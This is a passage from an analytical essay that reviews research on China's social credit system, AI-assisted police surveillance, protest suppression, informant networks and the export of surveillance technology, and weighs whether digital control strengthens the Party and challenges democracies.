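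The most direct evidence on automation comes from Vincent Brussee, who examined 28 cities that the central government chose in 2018 and 2019 as models for the rest of the country. Many advertised their use of artificial intelligence, and by mid-2020 the 28 cities together claimed to have collected 10 billion pieces of data, or more than 70 per resident. But Brussee found, in *China's social credit system is actually quite boring*, that one department in Anqing supplied 90% of the uploads, while many departments in Hefei uploaded at most 100 items a week. Cities that gathered more data did not blacklist more people and firms, and if anything blacklisted fewer.

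This last finding counts against Heilmann's feedback loop, because more data did not bring more correction. It is not conclusive, because Brussee also thinks local officials inflate their data to win promotion, which could hide a real link between data and correction. His figures on who ends up on the lists are easier to interpret. About 75% were listed for ignoring court orders, and most of the rest were companies with serious violations.

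In *China's digital paradox*, a second article from about 2021, Brussee concludes that people using simple digital tools ran almost the entire system, and that AI had little part in it. Agencies shared information through handwritten notes and the messaging app WeChat. He does not extend this finding to police surveillance, where fewer agencies have to cooperate.

*Algorithmic regulation at the city level in China* (Chen and Grossklags, 2025) nevertheless treats social credit as a prominent example of regulation by algorithm. The two descriptions are compatible if "algorithm" includes any fixed procedure for turning records into a result. Meritown's table of points is an algorithm in this sense, although a clerk could apply it with a calculator.

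### Real penalties and uneven rules

A simple system can still do serious harm, because a shop owner on the debtor list cannot board a plane whether a clerk or an AI model put him there. His family may suffer too. In July 2018 a court in Hengshui, Hebei province, proposed that seven private schools turn away debtors' children and remove those already enrolled. The plan set off a public debate about whether children should lose school places because of a parent's debts.

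Fragmentation also makes some abuses easier, because local officials can decide what counts as untrustworthy. Brussee reports that one city blacklisted a person whose online comments had supposedly caused panic about a coronavirus outbreak. In Inner Mongolia, officials threatened to blacklist parents who protested against teaching in Mandarin. These cases show that officials can use a system built mainly for debts and business offences for political ends, but not how often they do so.

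A national law could set limits on the social credit system. The government published a draft in 2022, but NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law* still listed it as not yet enacted in January 2026. Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026) mentions several planned laws, including ones on childcare, social assistance and state-owned assets, but none on social credit. In the meantime, officials rely on policy documents, agency rules and local regulations.

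### Integration since 2025

The government is still pursuing a more unified system. On 31 March 2025 it announced 23 measures from the central offices of the Party and the State Council, meant to bring all types of organisations and people under common rules. The state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, admitted that rules were still inconsistent and that agencies shared too little information. Ohlberg and colleagues had described the same problems more than seven years earlier.

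The planning agency has since standardised how companies clear their records. CMS's *Corporate Reputation in China* explains the rules on "credit repair", which took effect on 1 April 2026. A warning or small fine stays public for at most three months, a large fine for three months to a year, and a serious penalty such as the loss of a licence for one to three years. After the minimum period, a company that has corrected the fault can apply through the Credit China website to have the record removed, and should normally hear back within ten working days. If it submits false documents, that goes on its record for three years.

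These rules make the system more uniform, but they also give companies a predictable way to stop an earlier record from following them indefinitely from one regulator to the next.

Companies may get something closer to a single rating. Lexis China's *State Council Issues Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System* (2026) reports that the State Council's general office published a plan in spring 2026 to combine the government's company ratings with those of commercial agencies. The government's ratings would form the basis of a unified evaluation system, which would develop gradually. The proposed system is closer to the 2017 expectation than anything the central government had built by 2020, but it applies only to companies and is still a plan.

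AI could remove some of the practical obstacles that Brussee described, since current models can read and match untidy records that once took staff many hours to process. Lin Jianxing, a doctoral candidate in law at Sichuan University, examined the risks in an October 2026 article in the Journal of Sichuan Normal University. IANS's *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (2026) reports that Lin thinks AI could help officials assess risks and direct public services to those who need them. But bad data or a badly designed model could lead to unfair treatment, and without firm limits on the use of people's digital traces, a tool for managing risk could become one for monitoring behaviour.

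Lin also observes that ratings can affect people's access to loans, health care and government programmes even when they do not appear to change anyone's legal rights. A person might then have no formal decision to appeal. Lin is warning about where the system could go, and agrees that it remains fragmented and that few cities rate their residents. One of the article's examples is a platform in Anhui province that combines government databases to find low-income people who qualify for welfare.

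## Whether the model strengthens authoritarian rule and challenges democracies

Heilmann's claim that digital Leninism challenges democracies combines three questions: whether digital control makes the Party's rule more secure, whether it makes China more competitive, and whether other countries adopt it. The answers can differ. The Soviet Union was at the forefront of aerospace technology and still collapsed. A government good at preventing protests may still direct loans to the wrong firms, and a foreign city can buy Chinese cameras without its country changing how it chooses its leaders.

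### The plan to automate state security

*Programming China* (Hoffman, 2017), which MERICS published in December 2017, is the most systematic account of how technology might keep the Party in power. Hoffman traces the idea to long before Xi. In 1977 the Marxist theorist Yu Guangyuan wrote that managing a modern society would require technologies from the natural sciences. Party leaders later heard about cybernetics, the study of control through feedback, from the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen. Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, recalled listening to Qian while at the Central Party School in the early 1980s. In 1995 Jiang Zemin, then China's leader, called for faster automation of "economic and social management".

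Hoffman likens the result to autonomic computing, a term IBM coined in 2001 for computer systems that manage themselves. Such a system runs on feedback loops and must be able to reorganise itself, repair faults, improve its own performance and protect itself in an emergency.

Hoffman finds a Chinese counterpart for each of these abilities. The Central State Security Commission, created in 2013 and chaired by Xi, coordinates the security agencies. Grid management divides towns into small areas and gathers data on each, so officials can deal with trouble early. The social credit system was meant to make citizens regulate their own behaviour, though it turned out to reach far less of daily life than Hoffman's account assumed. In a crisis, defence mobilisation committees connect local officials with the security forces.

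An autonomic system only has to keep faults from bringing it down, so by this standard the Party can succeed even if protests continue. But Hoffman mostly describes a design and offers little evidence that its parts worked together. She also expects that the Party will still need propaganda, anti-corruption drives and loyal security forces.

Xiao Qiang's *The Road to Digital Unfreedom* (2019) focuses on the internet, where officials could use big data to predict protests and surges of public opinion and act before they grew. The law gave them strong powers to do so. From 2013, people who posted a defamatory rumour risked up to three years in prison if it drew more than 500 reposts or 5,000 viewers. A 2016 law required internet companies to censor banned content and give investigators information on request. The work still took many people, and state media reported in 2013 that the government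 had hired more than two million to monitor microblogs.

### Effects on protests and arrests

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether facial recognition reduces unrest. They combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Police and other security agencies bought more facial-recognition AI in the three months after unrest. A year after buying it, police departments hired fewer people, and a larger share of the recruits had desk jobs rather than patrol jobs.

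Simply comparing unrest in places with more and less AI could make the technology look useless or even harmful, because the places that buy the most are often those that already have unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but which the police cannot control. On days with unrest elsewhere in China, local weather helped predict whether a place would have unrest too. They then checked whether weather that favoured protest had less effect where the police had already bought more AI.

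An increase of one standard deviation (a common measure of how much places differ) in police AI reduced the effect of such weather on unrest by about a quarter. Where the police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, the reduction was about half. Cameras alone did not suppress unrest. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies made no significant difference either, so the result probably does not just reflect better local government.

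The estimate of a quarter is not very precise. In the main test it is statistically significant only at the looser 10% level, though it reaches the usual 5% level in a version that accounts for population. Only about a quarter of the recorded events are protests, and news reports may miss unrest that the authorities conceal, although counts from Radio Free Asia were similar. Beraja and colleagues caution that AI is one part of China's coercive power, and that they do not regard it as the main source of political stability.

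Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, studied what local governments do with better information. In Xu's theory, a dictator who cannot tell committed opponents from mildly discontented citizens has to use welfare and public services to keep the discontented from joining a protest. Once surveillance identifies the committed opponents, arresting them is cheaper than this spending.

Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance programme that China introduced in stages. The first phase, which finished in 2005, linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and ticket offices. If a petitioner on a police watch list booked a ticket to Beijing, the local police received an alert and sent officers to stop the trip. Xu used budget data on about 2,860 counties from 1994 to 2007 to compare counties in about 40 prefectures that had finished this phase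 early with counties elsewhere. Finishing early raised county spending on police, prosecutors and courts by 3.6% to 11.6%, depending on the method.

The second phase added street cameras in about 660 pilot counties, in three waves between 2008 and 2012. Xu matched these with 4,531 political detentions between 2006 and 2017, taken from a United States congressional commission's database. Pilot counties each detained about 0.1 more activists a year than other counties, which Xu describes as almost a doubling because the average was only 0.13 per county. The result held when Xu excluded Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where such arrests are most common.

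Welfare spending also grew more slowly in counties that had finished the first phase, as the theory predicts. In the camera counties, harvests of grain, cotton and oil crops fell behind, which Xu takes as a sign that local governments were investing less in farming. The harvest evidence is weaker, because a growing town might install cameras and lose farmland at the same time.

More arrests do not necessarily make a government safer, and Xu did not measure protests. The difference in arrests between pilot and other counties disappeared in 2017. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people may have learned to hide from surveillance. The data cannot show which explanation is right, so it is unclear whether the surveillance was a success or a failure for the Party.

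Together, the two studies are good evidence that surveillance helped local authorities find opponents and reduce unrest, at least for a few years. Their data end in 2017 and 2020, before AI models could read messages and interpret video cheaply. The effect on policing and censorship could be larger today, but neither study measures how much it has changed since then.

### The people behind the technology

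The political scientist Minxin Pei, author of *The Sentinel State* (2024), thinks most accounts overstate the role of technology. In an article for the China Leadership Monitor, he calls labour and organisation the backbone of Chinese surveillance. The authorities track "Key Individuals", including repeat petitioners and former soldiers. Cameras have many blind spots, so local officials and informants still have to check where these people are.

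WBUR (2024) reports Pei's figure of 16 million informants in China, more than 1% of the population. Pei told The Diplomat (2024) that the domestic security agency, China's secret police, probably has only about 100,000 agents. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had 91,000 full-time officers for a far smaller population. At the same ratio, China would have 8.4 million officers.

This contradicts part of Xu's argument. Xu wrote that modern dictatorships seldom use people for large-scale surveillance, because it damages trust and requires a big bureaucracy that could itself become dangerous. If Pei is right, China accepts those drawbacks and uses technology as well. People and technology also do different jobs, since a ticket system can flag a petitioner but somebody has to go to the station.

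Technology may still replace some of the human work, as the fall in police hiring that Beraja and colleagues found suggests. Replacing informants with cameras could also benefit the Party. In *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, Xu (2023) gave college students in two regions of China information about different kinds of surveillance. Digital surveillance was less likely than surveillance by people to undermine the students' trust in one another.

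But cameras may lose some of their effect as people grow used to them. Chen and Zhan (2025) argue in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* that constant monitoring makes people regulate themselves and watch each other, but that this wears off as they reassess the risk of disobeying. To maintain the effect, a government would presumably have to punish someone from time to time, which again requires officials.

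Those officials may not do their jobs. The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026), summarising research by Han Zhang, explains that rulers used to have few ways to check whether local police and grid workers patrolled and reported. Zhang calls the new arrangement a "two-layer panopticon", which suggests that rulers use digital tools to watch these workers as well as the public. If so, Pei draws too sharp a contrast between technology and organisation, because one of technology's main uses would be to make the organisation more reliable.

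Pei told China Media Project that during the Covid-19 pandemic, the government enforced lockdowns with both health-tracking systems that Alibaba and Tencent helped develop and grid management, which relied much more on people. He considers the approach quite effective. Yet it did not prevent protests over the lockdowns. WBUR mentions these protests as a possible exception to the absence of widespread political protest since 1989.

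### How digital control could weaken the Party

The Party also has to worry about its own officials, because big data may change how power is distributed within the state and so undermine the regime. Zeng argues that debates about digital technology neglect this distribution and focus on the state's power over society.

Hoffman's history shows how this could happen. The security chief Zhou Yongkang, whom Creemers cites as a danger to the leadership, oversaw much of the expansion of grid policing, and the officials who ran this apparatus gained personal power from the resources they controlled. Partly in response, the security commission of 2013 put the apparatus more directly under Xi. That makes a rival less likely, but also makes the system more dependent on one leader's judgment.

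Mansted (2020), in *Strong Yet Brittle*, argues that control also damages the information leaders receive. When the coronavirus appeared in Wuhan, local officials and hospital administrators suppressed reports and punished doctors who raised the alarm, which delayed Beijing's response. But once Beijing acknowledged the outbreak, it used its surveillance systems to enforce lockdowns quickly. Mansted describes a similar failure of information in Hong Kong in 2019, where Party leaders wrongly believed that the protesters' complaints were mainly economic and that the protesters lacked wider public support.

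Mansted also warns that AI systems can fail suddenly, and that officials may not notice errors in results they cannot explain. *Big data and the social credit system*, an analysis on the Government of Canada website, likewise concludes that technology reduces some of the Party's problems and magnifies others. These risks are plausible, but neither work measures how likely they are. The Party survived the crises in Wuhan and Hong Kong, but this does not refute Mansted, because a brittle regime can look stable until it collapses. That also makes the argument hard to test.

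### What companies and users contribute

In *The Digital Dilemma*, the opening chapter of their book *Governing Digital China*, Stockmann and Luo (2025) describe a system they call "popular corporatism", in which the central government sets the direction but needs the big platforms for their expertise, infrastructure and data. The platforms need users, who may post less or switch to another service if censorship or data collection goes beyond what Stockmann and Luo call the users' "bottom line". They find that large technology companies tend to censor less, and to resist sharing user data with the state, because most users prefer it that way. They therefore disagree with the many accounts of digital authoritarianism that treat companies as tools of the state.

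The arrangement may help the Party. In the interview *Governing Digital China, with Daniela Stockmann and Ting Luo*, Kuo (2026) summarises one of Stockmann and Luo's survey findings, that users who see platforms such as WeChat and Weibo as more open report more trust in the central government. The survey was nationally representative, but researchers can no longer conduct this kind of study in China.

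Openness may create trust, but people who already trust the government may also notice less censorship, and some respondents may have hidden their distrust. If Stockmann and Luo are right, though, the Party gains support partly by leaving some behaviour uncorrected, which is hard to fit into Heilmann's feedback loop. The Party can still withdraw this tolerance. Beraja and colleagues point out that even China's most successful entrepreneurs have no secure protection if the leadership turns against them.

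### Whether control makes China more competitive

Surveillance has clearly helped China's facial-recognition industry. Beraja and colleagues followed firms after their first contract with a security agency in a place that had recently had unrest. Within two years, these firms had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of almost half. About five of the ten were for commercial customers. Contracts with other government agencies in places with similar unrest had a smaller effect, and firms without any contracts did not appear to suffer.

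Access to government data is a likely reason. One police contract in Heilongjiang province called for a system covering at least 30 million people, and a company can use what it learns from such a project in products for shops or banks. But Beraja and colleagues counted software registrations, and they acknowledge that most of the products were small advances.

Authoritarian rule may also damage research and creativity. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) weighs this damage against the benefit of surveillance data for AI. Mansted feared in 2020 that Chinese companies were neglecting basic research in favour of quick applications. Any such damage has not kept China from becoming one of the leading countries in AI, as Beraja and colleagues observe.

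Facial recognition is an unusually favourable case, however, because the police are a major customer and their records go directly into the product. A company developing a battery or a medicine gains little from camera footage. The study also does not examine whether data help the state steer the economy. Stockmann and Luo note that long internet blockages may calm protests but also slow economic growth, which creates a new threat to stability.

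### Equipment sales and the spread of a political model

Surveillance contracts at home also help Chinese firms sell abroad. Beraja and colleagues found that a politically motivated contract tripled the likelihood that a firm would begin to export. That likelihood was low to begin with, since they identified only 176 export deals among 7,837 firms. They relied on public reports, which may miss some sales.

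Selling security technology to another country does not transfer the seller's political system. The researchers drew partly on the sources of a 2019 Carnegie Endowment report on AI surveillance in 75 countries. One of these sources describes Huawei's "safe city" service in Laos. Others cover an Israeli product for Brazil's federal police and security equipment that the German company Bosch supplied for the bridge linking Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macau. The Bosch deal did not mean that China had adopted Germany's political system.

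A government would need much more than equipment to copy China's model. Pei's account implies that it would need an organisation able to mobilise millions of informants and local officials. Stockmann and Luo's account adds strong domestic platforms and a national internet backbone controlled by local companies. Few countries have all of these. In the March 2026 interview, Stockmann and Luo discuss what popular corporatism requires and which other countries it might suit, but this is not evidence that any country has adopted it.

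Selling surveillance equipment can still bring China influence. Mansted argues that poorer authoritarian governments have bought Chinese surveillance tools that do not suit local conditions, and that their cities may become dependent on the supplier. Such a city might find it hard to oppose Beijing, even if its government works quite differently from China's.

Governments can also develop digital repression without China's example, facial recognition or a Leninist party. Xu recounts how Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela identified several million people who had tried to remove him from office in 2004. It put their names into a simple computer program and distributed the program throughout the bureaucracy. The people on the list later lost about 5% of their earnings.

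### The dangers within democracies

Soon after the Party congress of 2017, Mark Leonard, director of the European Council on Foreign Relations, questioned the contrast between democracies and dictatorships in his Social Europe essay *The Illusion Of Freedom In The Digital Age*. He does not mention Heilmann but responds to the same fear. Leonard thought the greatest danger was that the two systems would become more alike. In both, people would feel free while algorithms controlled by unaccountable companies or governments determined what they saw and chose.

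Leonard noted that Edward Snowden had revealed mass surveillance by the United States government, and that Facebook had admitted that 126 million Americans might have seen fake news during the 2016 election campaign. A friend who had worked for the Chinese search engine Baidu told him that the company tested how its users preferred to be censored. Leonard took this as a sign that Chinese companies, too, had to please their customers, and Stockmann and Luo later made a similar argument.

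Democracies continue to adopt similar tools. In 2025 the British government announced the use of live facial recognition to catch "high-harm offenders". *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on how AI enables authoritarianism, cites the announcement alongside research on predictive policing in Xinjiang.

Leonard gives too little weight to democracies' ability to correct themselves. In 2015, after Snowden's disclosures, Congress passed a law that, according to Xu, significantly restricted the government's surveillance of phone calls. Mansted cites a 2020 Dutch court ruling that a system for monitoring welfare recipients violated human rights. Leonard's warning about companies is harder to dismiss, because limits on government surveillance do not govern how private platforms choose what their users see.
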